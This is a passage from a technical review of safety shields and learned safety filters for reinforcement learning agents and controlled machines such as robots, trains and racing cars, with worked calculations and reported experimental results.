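Corsi and colleagues show the individual tasks in scatter plots and give no average over all 70, but the plots' axes give a rough idea of the times. On the coarsest grid, the axes run to 3 seconds for both methods. They run to 4 seconds for the dynamic shield and 10 for recomputation on the middle grid, and to 10 and 15 seconds respectively on the finest. Typical times are probably well below these limits.

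### How much the speed-up is worth

The factor of five is the best result on the finest grid, so it overstates the usual gain. It also comes from a comparison with the simplest form of recomputation, which starts from scratch at every step. Bajcsy and colleagues made their updates much faster by starting from the previous solution, and recomputing shields this way might be more competitive. Corsi and colleagues argue that any improvement to recomputation would also help the dynamic shield, since both use the same backward algorithm. That is true of a faster algorithm, but the two methods may not benefit equally.

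The comparison also overstates the dynamic shield's disadvantage in preparation time. Corsi and colleagues describe recomputation as needing no preparation, but it uses the same grid model as the dynamic shield, which takes minutes to build and so must be ready before the robot sets off. The dynamic shield's only extra preparation is computing the elementary shields, which takes between 1 minute and 9 minutes 25 seconds.

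The more serious difficulty is that adapting the shield can take longer than the robot's time step. The robot needs a new action every 0.1 seconds, so an adaptation that takes 0.5 seconds lasts five steps, and one that takes 3 seconds lasts thirty. The published procedure computes the new shield before the robot acts, so the simulated robot in effect stands still, with the disturbances switched off, until the shield is ready.

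A real robot could keep driving under its old shield while the new one is being computed, as the handover argument allows. The new shield would be slightly out of date when it arrived, because it would be based on the robot's view when the computation started. Suppose recomputation takes 2 seconds and the dynamic shield takes 0.4 seconds. The robot moves at most 0.05 units along either axis per step, disturbance included. In 2 seconds it can move a full unit, from the centre of the new map to the edge. It may well be outside the new shield's domain by then, and the handover would fail. In 0.4 seconds it moves at most 0.2 units, so the handover is much more likely to succeed. The speed-up is useful even though neither method keeps up with the time step.

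This robot can also stop or reverse, unlike the standard Dubins vehicle, which always drives forward. A slow shield is therefore easier to tolerate, because the robot can wait, which a fixed-wing aircraft could not do. Some shield still has to stay active during the wait, because the disturbance continues to move the robot.

The slowest steps can also take much longer than the average. If ten steps take 0.2 seconds each and one takes 3 seconds, the average is only about 0.45 seconds, but the robot still has to handle the 3-second delay. Corsi and colleagues report no worst-case times, and an onboard computer may well be slower than the one they used.

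They also do not report how often the shield intervened, how many tasks the robot completed or how long its routes were. They leave out safety and permissiveness because, they say, the construction guarantees both. The two methods compute the same shield and would steer the robot identically if computing time did not count, so these omissions matter little when comparing them. But the omissions do make it harder to choose a grid. The finest grid needs about six times as much preparation as the coarsest and makes each step slower. It should block fewer safe actions, but the published results do not show whether the robot therefore reaches its target more often.

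### When the preparation pays for itself

Let P be the extra preparation time, r the time for one recomputation and d the time for one adaptation of the dynamic shield. The dynamic shield uses less computing time in total once the number of rule changes exceeds

N = P / (r − d).

On the finest grid, P is 565 seconds. If we assume for illustration that r is 10 seconds and d is 2, then N is about 71. The robot's rule can change at every step, so 71 changes could occur in about 7 seconds of driving. A machine with the same computing times whose rule changed five times a day would take about two weeks to break even. If the rule changed only once, recomputation would take 10 seconds in total, while the dynamic shield would take 567.

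The result is sensitive to the difference between r and d. On the coarsest grid, where P is 60 seconds, the dynamic shield breaks even after 60 changes if r = 2 and d = 1, but only after 600 if d = 1.9.

However, the deadline for a new shield often matters more than total computing time. Ten minutes of computing on the evening before a mission does almost no harm, but a delay of a few seconds at the wrong moment may strand the robot. With r = 10 and d = 2, preparing in advance helps if the deadline is between 2 and 10 seconds. If the robot can wait 20 seconds, recomputing is good enough. If it needs a shield within 1 second, both methods are too slow, and the designers need a coarser grid or a shorter list of rules.

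Robots with the same dynamics and sensor range can also share one set of stored shields. But if new tyres make a robot slip more than the model allows, the designers have to rebuild the model and all the shields. This takes 19 minutes on the finest grid. About half of that time is spent on the model, which would also have to be rebuilt when recomputing shields at runtime.

Storing the shields also takes memory. On the finest grid, plain tables for all 1,156 elementary shields would take about 450 megabytes. Binary decision diagrams should reduce this considerably, but Corsi and colleagues don't report memory use.

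### Preparing pairs of rules

The elementary shields save the least work when the danger comes from two obstacles together, so the obvious next step is to prepare shields for pairs of obstacles in advance too. Designers can do this without preparing every combination.

On the toy road, the designers could also store the shield for "A and B". When both lorries appear, the program looks up that shield and has no more pruning to do.

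For the robot, 400 elementary rules give

400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs.

Computing the shields would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes at 0.15 seconds each. The finest grid has 667,590 pairs, and computing its shields would take almost four days at an average of 0.49 seconds each.

Most of these pairs are not worth storing. Two obstacles at opposite corners of the square hardly affect each other, and the elementary shields can handle them. If two obstacles can trap the robot between them only when they are at most two rows and two columns apart, the number of pairs falls to 4,218. Computing their shields would take less than 11 minutes at the same rate. A machine that needs more room to manoeuvre, such as a vehicle with a wide turning circle, would need more pairs because obstacles farther apart could still interact.

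Using pairs can also slow the first part of the online work. A map with 50 occupied cells contains 1,225 pairs, and intersecting all their shields could take more time than it saves in pruning. The program could instead intersect the 50 elementary shields and only the stored shields for pairs of cells that lie close together. Any selection that covers all the revealed rules gives the same final shield, because each stored shield is maximally permissive for its part of the rule.

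Even if designers prepare shields for every pair of obstacles, larger groups can still cause dead ends. On a three-lane road, two lorries side by side leave one lane open, but three block the road. The shields for the three pairs then help no more than the elementary shields did on the two-lane road, so the program has to find the dead ends during operation. Covering every triple for the robot would require more than 10 million shields. Designers can add shields for specific larger arrangements they expect, such as a closed gate that spans the road.

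### Looking only a few steps ahead

An older method avoids preparing shields by limiting the computation to the near future. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, developed it for machines that make decisions only now and then. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. The program uses this time to analyse the next decision:

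1. When the robot enters a corridor, the program builds a small model of what could happen until the robot reaches the next crossing and for a set number of turns after that, called the horizon. The model includes the routes that other moving agents might take, with their probabilities.
2. For each corridor that the robot could take next, the program computes the lowest probability of a collision that the robot can achieve within the horizon.
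3. When the robot reaches the crossing, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one.

If p is the risk of a corridor and p* the risk of the safest one, the shield allows the corridor when

δ · p ≤ p*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With δ = 0.5, a corridor may carry up to twice the lowest risk. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest choice. The safest corridor always passes the test, so this shield has no dead ends. But if every corridor is dangerous, it lets the robot take a large risk.

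If another agent commits to a route while the robot is still in the corridor, the program can also drop that agent's other routes from the model and update the risks. A corridor that already had zero risk still has zero risk, since it was safe for every route the other agent could have taken.

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake chooses a direction at every crossing and must not hit the other. They timed 200 computations. With horizons of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes. They compare this with a shield computed in advance for a similar game, which took about 6 hours for a horizon of 10 steps. That game had four opponents and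 a different map, so the comparison is approximate.

The time grows so quickly because each crossing within the horizon adds another choice. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give an upper bound on the number of states. If h is the horizon, l the length of the snakes, and n and m the numbers of crossings that the two snakes can reach within the horizon, the bound grows in proportion to

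h · lⁿ · lᵐ.

With h = 15, l = 10 and two crossings for each snake, this expression equals 150,000. With three crossings each, it equals 15 million. The expression does not depend on the size of the whole map, so the method suits large or changing environments.

Computing in advance suits the robot of Corsi and colleagues, which makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, much less well. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the average time between decisions is longer than the average computation. They give no limit on how long a single computation can take, so the machine must also be able to wait. They expect the method to fail if every state calls for a decision, because the program then has almost no time and far too many possible futures to consider.

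The guarantee also ends at the horizon, which can be too short for a machine that needs time to stop. The earlier car needs 32 metres, and therefore 4 seconds, to stop from 16 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 33 metres from a wall, a shield that checks 2 seconds ahead will let it carry on for another 0.1 seconds, because a car that then brakes will not hit the wall within 2 seconds. After those 0.1 seconds, however, the car will be 31.4 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time. A shield from a backward computation would block the delay.

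A horizon that covers the machine's longest recovery manoeuvre avoids this failure. In Snake, a horizon of 15 steps prevented every loss by collision while a simple agent was learning. The lookahead method can also handle other moving agents, which the dynamic shield cannot yet do, but it needs a model of how likely those agents are to take each route.

An agent trained with a shield can come to depend on it, so the shield may have to keep computing after training ends. Könighofer and colleagues trained a neural network to win at Snake by taking risks, once with a shield and once without. They then tested each version in 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. The network trained with a shield won 906 games with one and 698 without, while the network trained without a shield won 913 and 870.

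## Shields that loosen as measurements narrow an unknown quantity

Combining stored shields and searching ahead both require computation that delays the machine. Feng and colleagues avoid most of that delay by having an expert write a formula for the safe actions and prove it correct before operation. The formula contains symbols for quantities that are still unknown, such as how well a particular train brakes. During operation, the shield fills in the tightest bounds that its measurements support and checks each proposed action against the resulting formula. As the bounds tighten, the shield allows more actions. The method mainly addresses uncertainty about the system rather than the safety rule, although it can also handle some unknown rules.

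### One proof for every possible value

Take the train that must stop before a point e. Every T seconds its controller chooses a commanded acceleration u, which ranges from −B for full braking up to A. The train's actual acceleration is

θu + φ,

where θ is how strongly the train responds to commands and φ is a constant extra push. Nobody knows either number exactly, so the shield works with bounds: θ lies between θ_low and θ_high, and φ is at most φ_high. Under full braking, the train then slows at a rate of at least

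b = θ_low · B − φ_high.

The earlier stopping condition then becomes x + v²/2b ≤ e, where x is the train's position and v its speed.

For example, if the train is travelling at 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², θ_low = 0.8 and φ_high = 0.3, the guaranteed braking is 0.5 m/s² and the train needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to θ_low = 0.95 and φ_high = 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.9 m/s² and 222 metres are enough.

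Before the shield lets the train speed up, it checks that the train could still stop in time after the next T seconds. For a positive command u, the acceleration is at most a = θ_high · u + φ_high, so the shield allows u if

x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b ≤ e.

Suppose T is 1 second and u is 0.5. With the first set of bounds and θ_high = 1.2, the train needs about 457 metres to accelerate for a second and then stop, so at 430 metres from e the shield rejects the command and brakes fully. With the second set of bounds and θ_high = 1.05, the same manoeuvre needs about 255 metres, and the shield allows it.

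The expert proves that this formula is safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine decisions at separate moments with continuous motion. The statement to prove has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

The claim to prove is that if the condition Init holds at the start, then Safe holds however many times the controller makes an allowed choice (Ctrl) and the train moves for up to T seconds (Plant). The proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every cycle and rules out a violation. One invariant for the train is x + v²/2b ≤ e. The program KeYmaera X checks the proof.

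The bounds remain symbols throughout, so one proof covers all their values. The method needs no grid, and the proof covers the time between decisions as well as the decisions themselves. But the quality of the invariant depends on the expert's formula, which describes states from which the train can stay safe and may leave out other such states.

### Why new knowledge may only enlarge the safe region

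Feng and colleagues require proofs of four properties of the controller and its invariant:

- The invariant implies that the machine obeys the safety rule.
- Every allowed action preserves the invariant.
- At least one action is always allowed.
- Tightening a bound never makes the invariant false.

The fourth is the monotonicity condition mentioned earlier, that new knowledge must not make a safe state unsafe. The train's invariant meets it because raising θ_low or lowering φ_high can only increase b, which shortens the stopping distance. The shield also ignores any new bound looser than the one it has.

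A shield that relied on a best estimate of θ would fail the condition. Suppose it used the midpoint between θ_low = 0.8 and θ_high = 1.2, which is 1. With φ_high = 0.3, it would calculate that the train needs 286 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If a measurement then lowered θ_high to 1, the midpoint would fall to 0.9 and the calculated distance would rise to 333 metres. A train 300 metres from e would suddenly be too close, although the measurement had only narrowed the bounds. A shield that uses a guaranteed lower bound never strands the machine in this way, for the same reason that dropping rules never strands it.

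### Turning noisy measurements into bounds

The train's sensor measures its actual acceleration with some random error. Two readings taken under different commands are enough to estimate θ, because subtracting one from the other cancels φ. If the train accelerates at 0.55 when u = 0.5 and at −0.35 when u = −0.5, then θ is 0.9 and φ is 0.1.

When measurements are noisy, the shield must allow a small probability ε that a bound is wrong. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the upper bound from a single direct reading is the reading plus a margin of z·σ, where z depends on ε. Averaging n independent readings reduces the margin to z·σ/√n. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6, so with σ = 0.1 the margin is 0.56 for one reading and 0.056 for a hundred.

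The error probabilities of successive bounds add up, so designers set a total in advance, called the safety budget. Each statistical update uses part of it. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving but remain in force, so the shield keeps protecting the train without becoming more permissive. Feng and colleagues prove that the machine obeys its rule forever with probability at least 1 minus the budget, if the model and its noise assumptions are correct. A budget of 10⁻⁷ for each training episode adds up to a risk of at most 0.06 per cent over 6,000 episodes.

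A separate program, the inference policy, decides when to use the budget and how much weight to give each reading. The agent can learn this policy by trial and error, because a poor choice wastes budget but does not invalidate the guarantee. The policy must choose readings without seeing their values. Otherwise it could take a hundred readings and keep only the most favourable. If each had a 1 per cent chance of giving a false bound, the chance that at least one did would be 63 per cent. The shield never reuses a reading in a later control cycle, because the train's movements since then may depend on its value.

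### A quantity that varies along the track

On a hilly track, the extra push is a function of position, f(x), and a bound measured in one place may be wrong further on. The designers therefore assume an overall maximum F for the push and a maximum rate k at which it changes per metre. The shield uses them as follows:

1. It calculates the stopping distance as if the push were F everywhere.
2. It takes the local bound on the push and adds k times this distance, which gives a bound for the whole stretch.
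3. It recalculates the stopping distance with the smaller of this bound and F.

One of the experiments uses a train speed of 30 m/s, with B = 4 m/s², F = 2.5 m/s² and k = 0.002. The first step gives guaranteed braking of 1.5 m/s², so the train needs 300 metres to stop. If measurements show that the push is currently at most zero, it can be at most 0.6 m/s² anywhere in those 300 metres. The guaranteed braking is then 3.4 m/s², and the train needs only 132 metres.

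The formula stops there, but a second recalculation would reduce the distance to about 120 metres. The shield is therefore not maximally permissive, even given the information it has. A longer formula would allow more actions but might be harder to prove.

A reading becomes less useful as the train moves away from where it was taken. In this experiment, the sensor's standard deviation σ is 0.001 m/s², and a reading from 50 metres back adds a hundred times that much uncertainty, 0.1 m/s², so the shield does best to rely on the latest reading. In another experiment, the track is much smoother and the sensor much noisier (k = 0.00001 and σ = 1 m/s²). A reading from 50 metres back then adds only 0.0005 m/s² of uncertainty, so averaging many readings is better.

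### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings. The table compares an agent without a shield, one with a shield whose bounds stay fixed, and one with the adaptive shield. The figures are averages over three training runs. The agents without shields had access to similar measurements.

| Case study | Reward: no shield | Reward: fixed bounds | Reward: adaptive | Crashes without a shield: training | Crashes without a shield: testing |
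|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Train on varied, smooth tracks | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed in any of these runs. Feng and colleagues conclude that adaptive shields allow more aggressive control than fixed ones, and the rewards support this in every case.

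The train on one hill shows that a valid bound can still be too loose to help. The sensor errors were not normally distributed, so the shield had to calculate its margins with a general inequality. The agent earned 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality but 5.4 with the looser Chebyshev inequality, no better than with fixed bounds.

In the second case study, the train runs on randomly generated tracks and learns when to use its budget. On irregular tracks, a fixed policy that updated at every step earned 9.6, and one that updated every 20 steps earned 8.5. On smooth tracks with a noisy sensor, they earned 6.4 and 8.7 respectively. The learned policy earned 9.1 in both settings, somewhat less than the best fixed policy on irregular tracks and somewhat more on smooth ones.

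In the third, a robot has to find a bridge at night with a lamp that uses energy. The bridge is 2 metres wide, and its centre lies at an unknown point along the river. The shield lets the robot cross only where the bridge is certain to be, so the upper and lower bounds on the centre must be at most 2 metres apart before it can cross. The robot never crossed with fixed bounds, but with adaptive bounds it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it detected the bridge.

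In the last case study, an aircraft meets another that may or may not follow the rules for avoiding collisions. If the other aircraft does, a gentler manoeuvre is enough. A radio call and the other aircraft's flight path can each indicate that it complies, but each signal gives a false positive once in 10,000 times. One signal alone would exceed the error budget of 10⁻⁷. Because the signals are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸, so the shield can accept them together.

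Three runs without a crash cannot confirm an error probability as low as 10⁻⁷, so the main evidence for safety is the proof. When the budget was increased to 10⁻¹ per episode, the train on smooth tracks crashed 124 times on average during training. In the aircraft study, the same increase caused no crashes, and the reward rose from 6.6 to 10.1. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which gave a bonus for every step after the agent identified the other aircraft as compliant.

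Feng and colleagues' shield added between 2.5 and 14.3 per cent to training time, and at most about 2.4 milliseconds per step. Corsi and colleagues' dynamic shield takes up to a few seconds per step, though it handles a harder kind of unknown, an arbitrary arrangement of obstacles. Feng and colleagues' method is faster but requires expert work. The case studies required proofs of 32 statements, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. An experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour, but someone first had to find the right formulas.

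### Learning the dynamics from recent experience

Where no expert can supply such a formula, a program can learn the dynamics from data. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* does this for simulated robots whose friction or mass, for example, changes between episodes without their sensors showing it. Its function encoder is a set of k neural networks, g₁ to g_k, trained in advance. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

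x' ≈ b₁g₁(x, u) + … + b_k g_k(x, u).

During operation, the program adjusts only the k weights to fit the latest transitions. This is fast, and the policy can use the weights as a summary of the current conditions.

The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the outcome of each and discards those whose predicted outcome falls below a safety margin. It sets the margin by conformal prediction, which uses the size of past prediction errors to calculate a limit that the next error is unlikely to exceed. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, the basic version uses the 95th smallest error as the limit. The next error has at least a 95 per cent chance of falling within this limit if it comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. That may not be true just after friction changes, so the method uses a version that adjusts the limit over time.

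This guarantee is weaker than a parametric proof. It relates the encoder's prediction errors to the average rate of violations over a long run. A target of 0.01 would still permit an unsafe state in one step in a hundred. The margin can also widen after a series of bad predictions, so the shield may forbid an action it previously treated as safe. The monotonicity condition is meant to prevent this.

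The policy supplies the shield's candidate actions, so training also steers the policy away from actions with high long-term costs. The reduction in violations mentioned earlier was measured in the Safe-Gym robot simulations, where the method added only modest computing time.

### Learning the probabilities of random events

In other systems, the designers know what can happen but not how likely it is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates these probabilities from transitions recorded in earlier runs or in a simulator. It calculates a set of possible probabilities for each action in each state, and with high confidence all the sets contain the true values. The shield then keeps the risk of a violation below a chosen limit, even under the least favourable values in these sets.

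Suppose a robot may take a total risk of 10 per cent. Its first move leads either to a safe road or to a damaged bridge, and crossing the bridge carries a 40 per cent risk. If the probability of reaching the bridge is only known to lie between 0.1 and 0.3, a plan to cross it could have a total risk of 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent, so the shield rules the plan out. If more data narrow the range to 0.17–0.23, the total risk is at most 9.2 per cent and the shield allows the plan.

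The shield enforces the limit by tracking the remaining risk and making the agent divide it among the possible next states. Here the agent assigns a risk of 0.4 to the bridge and none to the road. This also avoids the conflict in Heck and colleagues' example with two risky branches. If the agent has assigned the permitted risk to one branch, the shield can allow the risky action there and block it in the other.

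The study proves, under mild assumptions, that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for the learned model. Any remaining loss of permissiveness comes from a lack of data and disappears as the number of samples grows. In the experiments, the shields kept previously unknown systems safe, and the agents recovered strong rewards as samples increased. Shields that relied on single estimates of the probabilities could violate the rule.

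*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* collects its data while the agent trains. By default, its shield allows an action if pessimistic estimates give the agent at least a 95 per cent probability of being able to stay safe for 100 steps afterwards. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose probability is within one percentage point of the highest.

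This is circular, because the agent cannot gather data on an action that the shield blocks. The train avoids the problem because it can learn θ from gentle commands and apply the result to full acceleration. But in a system where every action in every state has its own probabilities, there may be no safe substitute for trying the action. The method therefore lets the agent choose a random action in 5 per cent of steps, whether or not the shield allows it. When the random choices were limited to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

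These environments had between 202 and 2,000 states, and each configuration ran 100 times. In one of them, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy earned a reward of 30.35 but had a 99.2 per cent chance of a violation per episode. With the adaptive shield, the chance fell to about 4 per cent and the reward to 8.27. A shield given the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 at a similar risk, so poor estimates accounted for much of the lost reward.

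Pessimistic estimates did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the final policy had an 8.3 per cent chance of a violation, above the intended 5 per cent. The agent had found an imperfect route early and travelled it often, so the estimates for that route were precise. Better routes looked riskier only because the agent had rarely tried them, and the shield kept it on the familiar one. The default estimation method also has no statistical guarantee for finite data, though it converges to the true values if the agent tries every transition often enough.

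The first shield update, after 1,000 episodes, reduced the reward in three environments because it suddenly changed which actions the agent could choose. The reward recovered as training continued. This is direct evidence that a learning agent can adapt to a changing shield, but the safety rule itself stayed the same in these tests.

### When an unknown rule can be treated like an unknown system

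In the river example, the safety rule was unknown because it was unclear which part of the bank the robot could cross. Feng and colleagues could still use their method because the rule depended on one fixed number, the position of the bridge. In general, if the set of acceptable states G_p depends on an unknown constant p, designers can add p to the state as a component that never changes. "Stay in G_p" is then a fixed rule for the enlarged state, and only p remains to be measured.

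This works only if the shield starts strict and then loosens, as with uncertain rules, and the machine has somewhere safe to wait. The river robot can stay on its bank until it finds the bridge. A warehouse robot that treats all eight doors as shut can stay in its room until its sensors show which are open.

The unknown quantity must also stay fixed. If a train's stopping point is known only to be at least 500 metres away, a measurement showing that it is 800 metres away gives the train more room. If the scheduler then moves the stopping point from 800 metres to 500, the rule itself has changed, and the train may be going too fast to obey it. The same problem arises when a warehouse door closes after a robot has detected that it is open.

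Even when these conditions hold, the combined problem must be small enough to solve. The bridge adds one number to the state, and a short formula covers all its values. Corsi and colleagues' map would add 400 yes-or-no values. Without a short formula to cover them, stored shields are more practical.

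## Learned safety filters that take the rule as an input

Another way to cover a family of rules is to train one neural network on many of them before operation. The network takes the machine's state and the current rule as inputs and estimates how safe the machine is. When the rule changes, the program only has to change the input and run the network again, which takes milliseconds. This method doesn't need the finite list of elementary rules that stored shields require, or the formula that someone has to find for a parametric proof. But the network's estimates can be wrong, and there is usually no proven bound on the error.

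### The value of a state

The network approximates the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a machine can stay safe. Each state x has a margin ℓ(x), usually its distance from the boundary of the forbidden region, and the margin is negative inside that region. The value of a state is the lowest margin the machine will reach from there if its controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances do as much harm as possible.

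A program computes the value by looking one step further ahead in each round. It starts with V₀(x) = ℓ(x) and then repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) }.

The inner part finds the action with the best worst-case outcome. The outer minimum keeps the current margin if it is smaller than every later margin.

Suppose a car at 3 m/s brakes as hard as it can and moves 3 metres in the first second, 2 in the next and 1 in the last. If it starts 8 metres from a wall, its margin falls to 5, then 3, then 2, so the value is 2. If it starts 5 metres away, the margin falls to 2, then 0, then −1. The value is −1, so the car will crash whatever it does, even though it starts 5 metres from the wall.

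The states with a nonnegative value after k rounds are the same ones that remain after k rounds of the backward computation for shields. The value also measures how safe or unsafe each state is, which a list of safe states does not.

### The rule as an extra coordinate

As with the unknown position of the bridge in the river example, designers add the rule c to the state as a fixed coordinate:

(x, c) → (f(x, u, w; c), c).

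The margin also depends on c. If the wall is at e and the car is at x with whole-number speed v, the margin is e − x − v(v + 1)/2, so one function covers every position of the wall. For most machines, nobody can write down such a function, so a network has to learn it.

Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) developed this idea in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* because the alternatives were too slow. Bajcsy and colleagues had updated old solutions instead of starting again, but Borquez and colleagues considered this unsuitable for real-time use and limited to systems with few dimensions. Grid methods can handle about six dimensions, and each parameter of the rule adds one. A network avoids the grid and can be trained without solved examples. During training, a program picks random states, times and parameters and corrects the network wherever its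 output violates the continuous-time version of the recursion.

In one of their simulations, a vehicle is fleeing a pursuer when an engine failure halves its maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. This leaves the vehicle outside the safe set for the lower rate, so a handover between shields would fail. A shield permits no action in such a state, but the value function can still identify the action that reduces the safety margin least. The vehicle takes that action until its engine recovers, and it narrowly escapes. A vehicle whose filter still uses the full turning rate collides.

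Borquez and colleagues also simulated a rocket whose landing pad drifts and three vehicles whose required separations change. The vehicle simulation has nine state variables and three parameters. A follow-up study, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), applied the method to robots near people, with a parameter for how well the robot's model predicts a person's behaviour.

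### One filter for many racetracks

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, applied the method to a car near the limit of its tyres' grip. The car must stay on the track, so the margin is half the track's width minus the car's distance from the centre line. The network receives the following inputs:

- the car's motion, steering angle and drive force
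- the positions of both track edges over the next 254 metres, relative to the car
- the friction coefficient of the road, from 0.4 to 2.0
- the strength of the disturbances to guard against.

The network does not take the track's identity as an input, so the filter can run on a track it was not trained on. The value covers the next 12 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds. Sahin and colleagues trained the network with a solver from *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026). That solver had already produced a filter that worked on unseen tracks and on a small radio-controlled car.

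During operation, the program considers 129 candidate commands, including the one the driver or controller proposes. It predicts the state each command would lead to and looks up that state's value. A command passes if this value is not negative and has not fallen too sharply. The program applies the passing command closest to the proposed one, or switches to a learned recovery policy if none passes.

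The study used 38 circuits: 23 small ones, 4 full-size racetracks and 11 figures laid out on a skidpad, a paved area for testing cars. To test generalization, Sahin and colleagues trained on the first 27 and tested on the 11 skidpad figures. They deliberately tuned the simulated driver badly, so that it left the track in every run without a filter. With the filter, it never did. The table compares the filter with ones built for each test track, at a friction of 0.92:

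| Filter | Runs that left the track | Share of commands changed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | – |
| Trained on other tracks | 0% | 74.2% | 13.07 m/s |
| Built for the test track | 0% | 74.1% | 13.16 m/s |

The filter kept the car on the track in every run on unseen tracks, at all six friction levels tested, from 0.4 to 2.0. Compared with filters built for the test track, its intervention rate differed by at most 1.2 percentage points and the car's speed by at most 0.09 m/s. The differences were larger when compared with filters built for the exact friction level, at up to 2.6 percentage points and 0.45 m/s. Friction is probably harder to generalize over because it changes how the car moves, while a new track changes only where the car may go.

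These results show that generality reduces performance only slightly, but they are weaker evidence of safety. With 30 runs at each friction level, there is about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures even if the true failure rate is almost 10 per cent. The filter also intervened so often that it was controlling the car most of the time.

Sahin and colleagues then installed the filter in a full-size electric car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the track. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations close to 1 g. The filter changed 84 per cent of the driver's commands and often reversed the steering near the edge. The car stayed within the limits in every session. They also compared three filters using an automatic driver on an oval course. One was trained on the skidpad figures, one was trained only on other circuits, and one was fine-tuned on the test course. Average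 lap times differed by only 3.1 per cent.

However, "within the limits" refers to the car's centre of gravity, so a car 2 metres wide could have its side almost a metre over the line without breaking the rule. The trials also covered only two courses, both on dry ground.

### What happens if the filter gets the wrong rule

The filter does not measure friction, so something else has to supply the right value. Sahin and colleagues tested what happens when that value is wrong. They combined nine true friction levels with nine assumed ones, from 0.52 to 1.32, and ran each of the 81 combinations 30 times. The car stayed on the track when the error was no more than about 0.1. Beyond that, failures rose quickly:

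| True friction | Friction given to the filter | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

When the true friction was 0.92, misjudging it by 0.3 in either direction caused about 90 per cent of runs to fail. Overestimating grip leads to failure because it overstates how well the car can turn and brake, so the filter intervenes too late.

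Underestimating grip also caused failures, which is more surprising. For the train in the previous section, a low estimate of braking power was always safe because the proof covered every braking power above the lower bound. The racing filter's value, however, is for one exact friction level. Sahin and colleagues explain that commands suited to low grip can take a car with more grip off the track. A cautious estimate is therefore safe only if the filter allows for every value the estimate is meant to cover.

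One remedy is to query the network at several friction levels and use the lowest value. Sahin and colleagues did this for a band of 10 per cent on either side of the assumed friction. The car again stayed on the track in every run, but its average speed on unseen tracks at a friction of 0.92 fell from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s. The method still does not strictly guarantee safety across the whole band, because each friction level may require a different action and the car can take only one.

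The filter worked on the real car with assumed frictions of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, when the ground's actual friction was 0.92. These errors are within the range that was safe in simulation. Sahin and colleagues did not test the real car with assumed frictions of 0.72 or 1.12, the values at which failures first occurred in simulation.

Even a correct value from the network can become outdated, because it is based on friction staying the same for the next 12 seconds. If the car drives from dry tarmac onto a wet patch, the usual handover condition requires the car's state to have a non-negative value for the lower friction as well.

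### A rule given as an image

Engineers can measure track edges and friction, but writing down a margin for "do not spill the sweets" is much harder. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) solved this for a robot arm lifting an open bag by using a world model. This is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A second network learned from labelled images which latent states count as spills. The program could then learn the value function from predicted futures without spilling anything more, but the resulting filter enforced only one rule.

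AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, makes the rule an input. The world model turns the user's image of what to avoid into a latent state z_c. The program needs a margin that says how close the current latent state z is to z_c, and it builds one as follows:

1. A small network, the projector, converts both latent states into new lists of numbers that keep only what matters for the rule, such as the positions of objects. It learns this from labelled pairs of images.
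2. The program calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. The margin is the negative of this similarity, so it falls as the scene becomes more like the forbidden image.

A threshold δ determines how similar a scene must be before it counts as forbidden. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, the method described earlier for prediction errors. They collect pairs of images that a person considers similar enough to count as the same failure. They then use the margins of these pairs to choose δ so that the chance of missing a new such pair stays within a permitted rate.

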